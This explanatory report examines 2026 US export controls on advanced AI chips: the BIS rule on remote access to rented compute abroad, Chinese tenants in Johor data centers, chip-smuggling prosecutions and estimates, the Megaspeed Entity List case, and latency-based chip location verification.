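BIS adopted the second step's position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also took the view that foreigners could use a program on an American server without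 a license, provided they could not download it.

These opinions concerned cloud computing in general and predate the AI chip controls by years. Once BIS began restricting chips because of what people could compute with them, the opinions left a large gap in the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that rentals to Chinese companies were legal even when the data center was in the United States. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of these rentals.

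### Where the rented chips are

Most of the documented rentals are in Southeast Asia, especially in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region's data centers to get access to Nvidia's best chips. According to TechSpot, a Singapore-based data center executive called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the latest hardware legally. ByteDance later planned a $2.5 billion deployment in Malaysia, which TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes as within the rules at the time.

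According to the newsletter ChinaTalk's analysis of Epoch AI's data on large data centers, three facilities in Johor hold about 94% of the tracked computing power at foreign sites with apparent Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, at Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the remainder is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The tenants' identities are partly guesswork. DayOne reports that 69% of its revenue comes from one company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, also names ByteDance as DayOne's biggest customer.

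The headquarters rule does, however, require a license for restricted chips going to data centers that Chinese companies own abroad. Alibaba Cloud has six in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The 1.1 million chips that ByteDance and Alibaba failed to get licenses for were meant for such sites. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

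Carnegie counted more than $21 billion of investment by large cloud companies in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. It also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Their attempts are evidence of demand, but they don't establish how much the entities obtained or what they used it for.

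Renting has also given Chinese developers better chips than they could legally buy, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In an analysis cited by ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell training in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers must have rented or smuggled those chips, but the analysis can't show which.

### How much computing power China rents

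The published estimates differ by almost a factor of two:

| Source | Date | Rented share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | More than a third | All Chinese AI compute |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 24% by the end of 2026 | All Chinese AI compute |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About a fifth | All Chinese AI compute |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About a third | Compute suitable for frontier training |

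The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that about three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News. Before the new rule, it expected the rented share to reach 31% by the end of 2027.

Chinese companies almost certainly rented more computing power in November than in April, although ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of all Chinese compute fell. By ChinaTalk's count, the sites in Johor and Batam added computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October. ChinaTalk produced the lower share with a new model of China's total supply, so the main change was in its estimate of the compute that China doesn't rent.

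ChinaTalk estimates that China rents the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. If that is a third of China's total, the country has 2.4 million H100-equivalents from other sources, and if it is a fifth, 4.8 million. Those sources include Chinese-made chips, older stockpiles, licensed imports and smuggled hardware, all of which are harder to count than rented chips housed in a few very large buildings in Johor. The amount China rents is therefore better established than the share of its total that is rented, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

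The table's last row is probably the most relevant to frontier AI. ChinaTalk looked for compute in clusters of more than about 2,000 chips because a developer can't use scattered chips for a big training run. Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they account for more of the compute in large clusters. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents are roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, though several Chinese companies share them.

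### The new license requirement

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a restricted chip or server needs a license if they know it is going to a data center, in any country, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The section does not require a license for renting out computing power itself. Ultimate parents count as they do under the headquarters rule. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable.

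To apply the limit, an operator adds up the TPP of all the chips the restricted companies can use. Chips in separate buildings count together if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The link can be purely digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two sites.

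The license requirement still applies after the chips arrive. Suppose a Norwegian data center bought 2,000 H100s for European customers and in 2027 rents 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, although the chips never move, so the data center needs a license. An American company running the site would need one too, because the rule has no exception for American operators abroad, as WilmerHale notes.

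The license requirement also covers indirect customers. If the Norwegian operator rents the chips to a German software company, it still needs a license if it knows that company is training models for the Hangzhou company, or merely providing models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to rewrite contracts to find out what their customers' customers are doing.

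BIS expects chip sellers to do much of the checking. A seller must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers and their owners. If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows that a restricted company will use the chips, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. When a seller ships without a license, it must also warn the buyer that a later change of customers might require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also inform a company that a particular shipment needs a license.

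Commercial recommender systems, which only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, are exempt. A data center can supply unlimited computing power for them if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS argues that the systems behind online shops and social media feeds don't pose the same threat. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

The exemption could matter a lot because ByteDance, the apparent main tenant in Johor, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. It also trains language models, and the same chips can do both. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 licenses, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The word "exclusively" in the definition is meant to prevent that, but BIS would need a way to learn what ByteDance runs on the chips each day.

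For everything else, BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply. ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding these cases and that BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year. Applicants therefore have little idea whether BIS will refuse most applications.

BIS treats renting more leniently than buying, at least on paper. If a Chinese company applied to buy 10,000 H100s for a site in Johor, it would face a presumption of denial. If it rented the same chips from a Malaysian company, the Malaysian company's application would get case-by-case review. BIS narrowed the difference by asserting that the 2023 headquarters rule already covers some rentals:

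| | Headquarters rule, as BIS now interprets it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| When a rental needs a license | A restricted company is the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's compute | Restricted companies have access to more than 12 million TPP |
| Review | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| Start date, according to BIS | November 2023 | November 2026 |

A data center in Johor that exists mainly to serve ByteDance would seem to fall under both columns, and so under the stricter review. BIS tells companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, although they may have relied on the agency's advisory opinions.

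### What a developer can do below the limit

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s are enough to exceed it, as are five GB200 racks of 72 chips each. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the limit every year without a license.

At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 2.3e24 operations in 90 days:

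760 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds = 2.3e24

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2e25 operations, nearly nine times as many. The limit applies to the number of chips, not to how long a company rents them, so a developer could reach that total by training for longer. The next table shows how long that would take with 760 H100s.

| Training run | Estimated operations | Time needed on 760 H100s |
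|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | About 2 years |
| GLM-4-Plus (2024) | 3.6e25 | About 4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | About 53 years |

The limit is therefore far below what any frontier run needs. Even the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. A university or small company can still rent enough chips to train modest models.

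BIS set the limit low to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, but running them will be harder to restrict. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If it pooled those chips for a single training run, the sites would arguably become linked data centers, and slow connections between them would waste much of their speed. But to serve a finished model, each cluster can hold its own copy and answer its own users, which the rule seems to allow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule doesn't settle whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate Chinese customers, which could make the limit much looser or much tighter in practice.

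### Rentals that began before the rule

The rule has no exemption for existing contracts. A data center already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Filing an application by that date isn't enough. ChinaTalk describes BIS as remarkably slow to process licenses, so some operators may have to cut off customers while their applications are pending.

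Lawyers disagree about what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. The rule threatens "future export restrictions", which suggests the operator would have trouble buying more American chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* also lists fines, criminal charges and a place on a trade blacklist. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the existing rentals would violate or define "significant", though BIS apparently means the 12 million TPP limit.

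### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out computing power is a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 act to remote use of technologies, including AI chips, through the cloud. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the extra power, and doubts whether current law supports every part of the rule.

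BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, which is reasonable for new shipments. BIS has long required licenses for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they are meant for a weapons program or a foreign military. Blocking a chip shipment to a data center because of who will use it is the same type of control. The claim is weaker for chips already in place, because BIS has to call a new rental contract a transfer of hardware. But an operator would have trouble getting a court to decide the question, since the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies.

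The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, according to Carnegie, and passed it again in January 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). The Senate has not passed it, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that the House vote came in the same month as the rule allowing H200 sales to China, and that the two sent mixed signals about US aims.

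### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't appear to cover renting chips in the United States. A chip in a Virginia data center has not been exported, and an "in-country transfer" can only take place within a foreign country, according to National Law Review. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, train a model and download the weights. Analysts told The Straits Times that this was one of several loopholes and drafting errors, which they blamed on haste.

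ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point. That may not be easy, because BIS's power over a chip depends on someone exporting or transferring it. Closing this gap might require the Remote Access Security Act.

Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of data center capacity abroad by 2029. ChinaTalk expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so American operators could in principle meet all of that demand. But American AI companies are already competing for the same capacity, and the government could monitor Chinese tenants much more closely in Virginia than in Johor. An American cloud company would also risk a political scandal. In early November, before the rule existed, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

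### Whether the government will enforce the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce section 744.24 but did not write it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the Treasury Department's role as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. About a week after the rule's release, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang under pressure from President Trump, which ChinaTalk took as a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would be strict.

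Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, is more optimistic. He told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a big shift. Geography supports his view, because if nearly all of the large rented clusters are in a handful of buildings, officials need to examine a few operators rather than thousands of shipments. Those operators also depend on American chips and Western banks. Citi and JPMorgan have added export-control terms to a proposed $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, and a violation could let them declare a default, according to Freedom Bunker.

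Smaller operators and intermediaries will be harder to police. A Chinese company can rent through a firm that hides its ownership, and a data center can claim that it serves only recommender systems. The rule could also encourage smuggling, since chips that Malaysian operators can no longer rent to Chinese customers would still be valuable in China.

### The burden on operators in other countries

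Most data centers outside the United States have no large Chinese customers and won't need a license under section 744.24. Katten sees the lack of a ban on American chips in allied countries as good news for those countries. But every operator that buys restricted chips must prove to its supplier that it screens its customers, and must track how much computing power companies with Chinese parents use across its sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects existing contracts to lack the necessary rights to information. An operator may find it simplest to turn away Chinese customers even when they are below the limit.

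Malaysian operators have the most to lose. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the Malaysian government approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Not all of this investment depends on renting AI chips to Chinese companies, since many of the country's data centers run social media and online shopping services. A separate part of the same rule also requires a license for restricted chips going to Malaysia, so operators there face checks on both their purchases and their customers.

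### Early effects on contracts

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from early December. Some of that business could return if BIS grants licenses, since the total includes delays. The total also covers little more than two weeks, when most operators were still working out whether the rule applied to them.

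Other changes since November are harder to attribute to the rule. DayOne told its lenders that it was ending an 18-megawatt lease in Malaysia with a unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. BIS had just put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which was reason enough to end the lease. DayOne also postponed a stock market listing worth up to $5 billion, but it had been reconsidering the plan since October, when data center stocks were falling. One property consultant told The Straits Times that investors in Johor had become more selective but had not left.

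SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and keep running finished models abroad. That would fit the rule's limit, since developers can serve users from small, separate clusters. They would then have to train on whatever chips they can buy, make or smuggle into China.

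## How have restricted chips reached China, and how are the rules enforced?

Chinese buyers have obtained restricted chips mainly through intermediaries, most of them in Southeast Asia, that misstated who the final customer was. Estimates of the number smuggled range from tens of thousands to more than a million. Since 2025 the US government has charged 17 people with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for exports to five more countries because of the risk of diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user or place that its license or exemption does not cover.

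### How diversion works

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS restricted the H800, which Chinese companies had been able to buy legally. Gregory Allen reported in his 2025 *Written Testimony* to a House committee that he had found no public evidence of it before then. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. In mid-2024, The Information interviewed participants in eight separate networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

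Prosecutors describe much the same sequence in each large case. An intermediary orders servers, claiming they are for its own use or for a customer in a country where they need no license, and sends them on to China once they arrive. The purchase looks lawful to the manufacturer because, until November 2026, a Malaysian or Thai buyer without a Chinese parent company needed no license. The crimes are making the false statements and shipping the servers to China without the required license.

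Very little of this trade appears in public records. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports on a search of Chinese tenders by C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government. C4ADS found sales of 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade records from 2022 to 2025, it found another $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips that the documents named.

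The Financial Times spoke to sellers and concluded that over $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025). Distributors in three provinces sold racks of B200s for about $500,000 each, 50% above the American price. Demand for these chips fell somewhat after Washington allowed H20 sales again, which suggests that some buyers prefer a weaker legal chip to a smuggled one.

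### The largest prosecutions

| Case | Announced | Hardware | Value | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | December 2025 | H100 and H200 chips | $160 million | The owner and his company pleaded guilty; two other people face charges |
| Super Micro's co-founder and two others | March 2026 | Servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
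| Earthmade Computer | October 2026 | Servers with A100 and H100 chips | More than $300 million | The owner was arrested; the case is pending |

In the second case, an indictment accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro, and two associates of conspiring to send servers to China without licenses. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that a Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Headlines such as that of Scannell (2026), *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, describe the whole sum as diverted.

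The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking copies of the servers to deceive inspectors, including the manufacturer's auditors. Scannell reports that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor in the case, also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the servers, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

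Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty, with a trial date of 2 November 2026, and that the third defendant, a sales manager in Taiwan, is a fugitive. It also identifies Alibaba as the recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

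According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the FBI alleges that Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, sold the hardware to the Chinese government. The allegation bears on the military argument for the controls. If prosecutors prove it, the transfer to the Chinese state would be much larger than the small batches Reuters found in tender documents. L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment: 27 H100 servers, bought for about $7.6 million and shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

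If each of those servers held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per H100. At that price, the hardware in all three cases would amount to roughly 85,000 H100s, about half the 160,000 in the earlier example of a frontier training run. The true number could be higher, because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, or lower, because prosecutors may not be able to show that all the hardware reached China.

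According to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*, the Justice Department publicized its charges over H200s in the Hao Global case just as President Trump was announcing that Nvidia could sell the same chip to China. The Hao Global sales were still crimes because nobody had a license for them.

Taiwan has also charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip. Seventy-four of the servers allegedly reached China after the suspects declared Japan as the destination. Investigators discovered the scheme while looking into drug smuggling.

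### How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers infer the total from documented cases, advertisements, trade statistics or power use.

| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 | Press reports and online listings, combined in a probabilistic model |
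| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Documented cases, plus an allowance for undetected smuggling |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024–25 | About $3 billion of hardware, through Malaysia only | A mismatch in trade statistics |
| SemiAnalysis, November 2026 | "Recent years" | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | A model of chip production and destinations |

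The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of how many restricted chips have reached China. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) summarizes the study. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called this evidence patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same goods twice. Their range is therefore wide, and its upper end is more than ten times its lower end.

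In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on another year of cases, indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is roughly the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% confidence range. The rest of the range depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, which is the hardest part to judge. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names smuggling as one of the two main reasons that nobody can estimate the country's total precisely.

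Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used trade data to test one route, through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 90,000 H100s at the price in the Lui case. Such gaps also arise when customs services classify goods or assign countries of origin differently, so this one supports the smuggling estimate but doesn't prove it.

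SemiAnalysis gives the largest estimate, with the least explanation. It puts the restricted Nvidia hardware that has ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, excluding chips such as the H20 and H800 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, but it published neither a chip count nor a range. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes that this power covers only the processors, which gives 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts. But if SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centers, its figure would equal about 1.1 million H200s, because each draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. That is within Epoch AI's range, while 1.5 million B200s would be more than 3 million H100-equivalents, about twice the upper limit of that range. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of a year more smuggling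 than Epoch AI's.

Press accounts sometimes inflate estimates of chip smuggling. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips, which is more than the top of the range Epoch published.

By every estimate, smuggling was large enough to matter. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be more than enough for Grok 4's training run, estimated at 5e26 operations, if one developer had them all. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and chips scattered among them are of little use for a single large run.

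### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Bloomberg's review of trade records found that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, much of which it rented to Alibaba. Renting was lawful on the usual reading of the rules, but sending the chips to China would have been illegal. Under the headquarters rule, the original sales would also have been illegal if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. US investigators have been examining the company's ownership and the smuggling allegations for more than a year.

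The Commerce and Justice departments set out a timeline in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an inquiry after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
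- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. It has not announced charges.

Nvidia's list is company policy and does not legally bind other sellers. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 licenses, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critique of the joint statement on the conservative site RedState. He also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The departments answered neither point.

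BIS could have made the ban binding by adding Megaspeed to its Entity List, but it did not do so for more than a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had been pushing for a listing and that Commerce "had the pen". *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. Trump's explanation fits BIS's wider record. The bureau had added no one to the list since October 2025, and *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it had also held off adding the Chinese companies DeepSeek and CXMT. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry.

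Restricted chips have reached China mainly through smuggling, often by way of shell companies and intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules through licensing, inspections and civil penalties, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

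On 23 November, BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a license for every item subject to the EAR and face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the notice, points out that BIS does not say in it that any diversion occurred. BIS can list a company on grounds of risk alone, so outsiders can learn little from the listing about what investigators have found.

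Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business. Apex Enterprise Solutions, another listed company, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal avenue to fight the listing.

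Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in the company, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

The strongest public evidence of chips physically reaching China concerns people around Megaspeed more than the company itself. Il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente* reports that Bloomberg found two Nvidia Blackwell racks listed as collateral in Chinese banks' loan papers and linked them to Alice Huang's network. Jensen Huang had argued that these racks, which weigh about a ton and a half, were too bulky to smuggle.

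### Whether the listing covers Nvidia's chips

McGuire also objected that the listing might not stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. When BIS has listed Chinese companies over their access to advanced chips, it has usually added a "Footnote 4" designation, which applies the EAR to certain foreign-made products destined for the listed company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes how BIS used the designation in October 2023 to require licenses from foundries that made chips for 13 listed Chinese entities. BIS did not give Megaspeed this designation. Since TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, McGuire argued, the listing might not apply to them.

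BIS replied that exporting any advanced chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. The argument can be checked in three steps:

1. The Entity List notice requires a license for all items subject to the EAR.
2. A Taiwanese-made H100 is subject to the EAR anyway, under the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items.
3. The H100 therefore needs a license to go to Megaspeed, and BIS will presume denial.

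BIS is right about the most important chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reaches the same conclusion but identifies a gap. Without Footnote 4, foreign-made products outside the advanced computing entries, such as weaker AI chips and some networking hardware, may not be subject to the EAR, so Megaspeed might still be able to buy them. The listing's force also depends on the worldwide scope of the other rule, so the missing footnote would matter a great deal if BIS went back to the narrower scope it used before 2025.

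### The license requirement for five countries

Listing companies one at a time does little to stop intermediaries that can set up new ones. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have therefore needed a license to send advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS found an unacceptable risk of diversion in all five. It reviews applications case by case, according to Eastland and Diaz.

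The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

The choice of countries fits the court cases. Lui allegedly named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and the intermediary in the Super Micro case was reportedly in Thailand. A license application would have made both buyers explain their orders to BIS before any server left the factory, and BIS could have compared those orders with the size of their business.

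But BIS may grant a license based on false information. Applicants can submit the same false documents that deceive manufacturers, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled a government inspector in person. The exemption for American-owned buyers could also attract smugglers, because it depends on who owns the buyer and doesn't require anyone to check the buyer. In the Hao Global case, prosecutors say the defendants falsely described some of the goods as meant for customers in the United States. Monthly reports would help BIS notice a fake American buyer, but only after the chips had shipped.

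Smugglers can also use other countries. The suspects in Taiwan declared Japan as the destination, and in 2025 sources told the Financial Times that Nvidia hardware was reaching China through European countries to which exports need no license. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five, but each addition burdens more lawful buyers, and the United States is unlikely to add Japan or Germany.

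### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

BIS has few people abroad to monitor a trade worth billions. In 2024, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer claims and are being used as promised. A check works well for detecting missing servers when nobody has prepared for the visit, but the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had prepared.

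Investigations have been slow. BIS listed Megaspeed about two years after opening its inquiry, and the alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. Delay is especially harmful with AI chips because a developer can train several models on diverted chips while investigators build a case, and seizing the hardware afterwards doesn't undo the training.

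The government measures its success by the 17 defendants charged in six investigations. The joint statement also credits the administration with an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration, but it gives no amounts, and the figure covers all export-control cases. A conspiracy to violate the 2018 export control act carries up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. These penalties are heavy enough to deter a company with a reputation and assets in the United States, but they are less likely to deter a front company with no assets or a defendant who stays abroad, as the fugitive in the Super Micro case has.

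In practice, BIS relies on manufacturers to catch suspicious orders. Manufacturers know their customers' order histories and can refuse a sale without proving anything in court, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed in June 2025. But they also profit from the sales they are supposed to question. Nvidia has since formed an export control committee to oversee compliance.

BIS also needs help from foreign governments, since its agents can't search a warehouse in Johor on their own authority. Malaysia has announced that it will advise its data centers not to provide space or services to the seven newly listed companies. This could affect hardware Megaspeed already has, which no new export restriction would remove. Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, but sources described limited cooperation from Washington, RedState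 reports.

### Checking where chips are

Location verification would let officials check a chip's whereabouts without visiting it. The simplest method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

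maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, and the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 500 kilometers away, so it can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow reply is weaker evidence that it has moved, since the network might just be congested.

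It would have helped in the Super Micro case. A nonworking copy of a server has no chip that can sign the message, so a warehouse staged with copies would not have produced valid responses. A smuggled chip kept off the network would not respond either. Inspectors would still have to find out whether an unresponsive chip was broken, in storage or in China, but they would know which chips to ask about.

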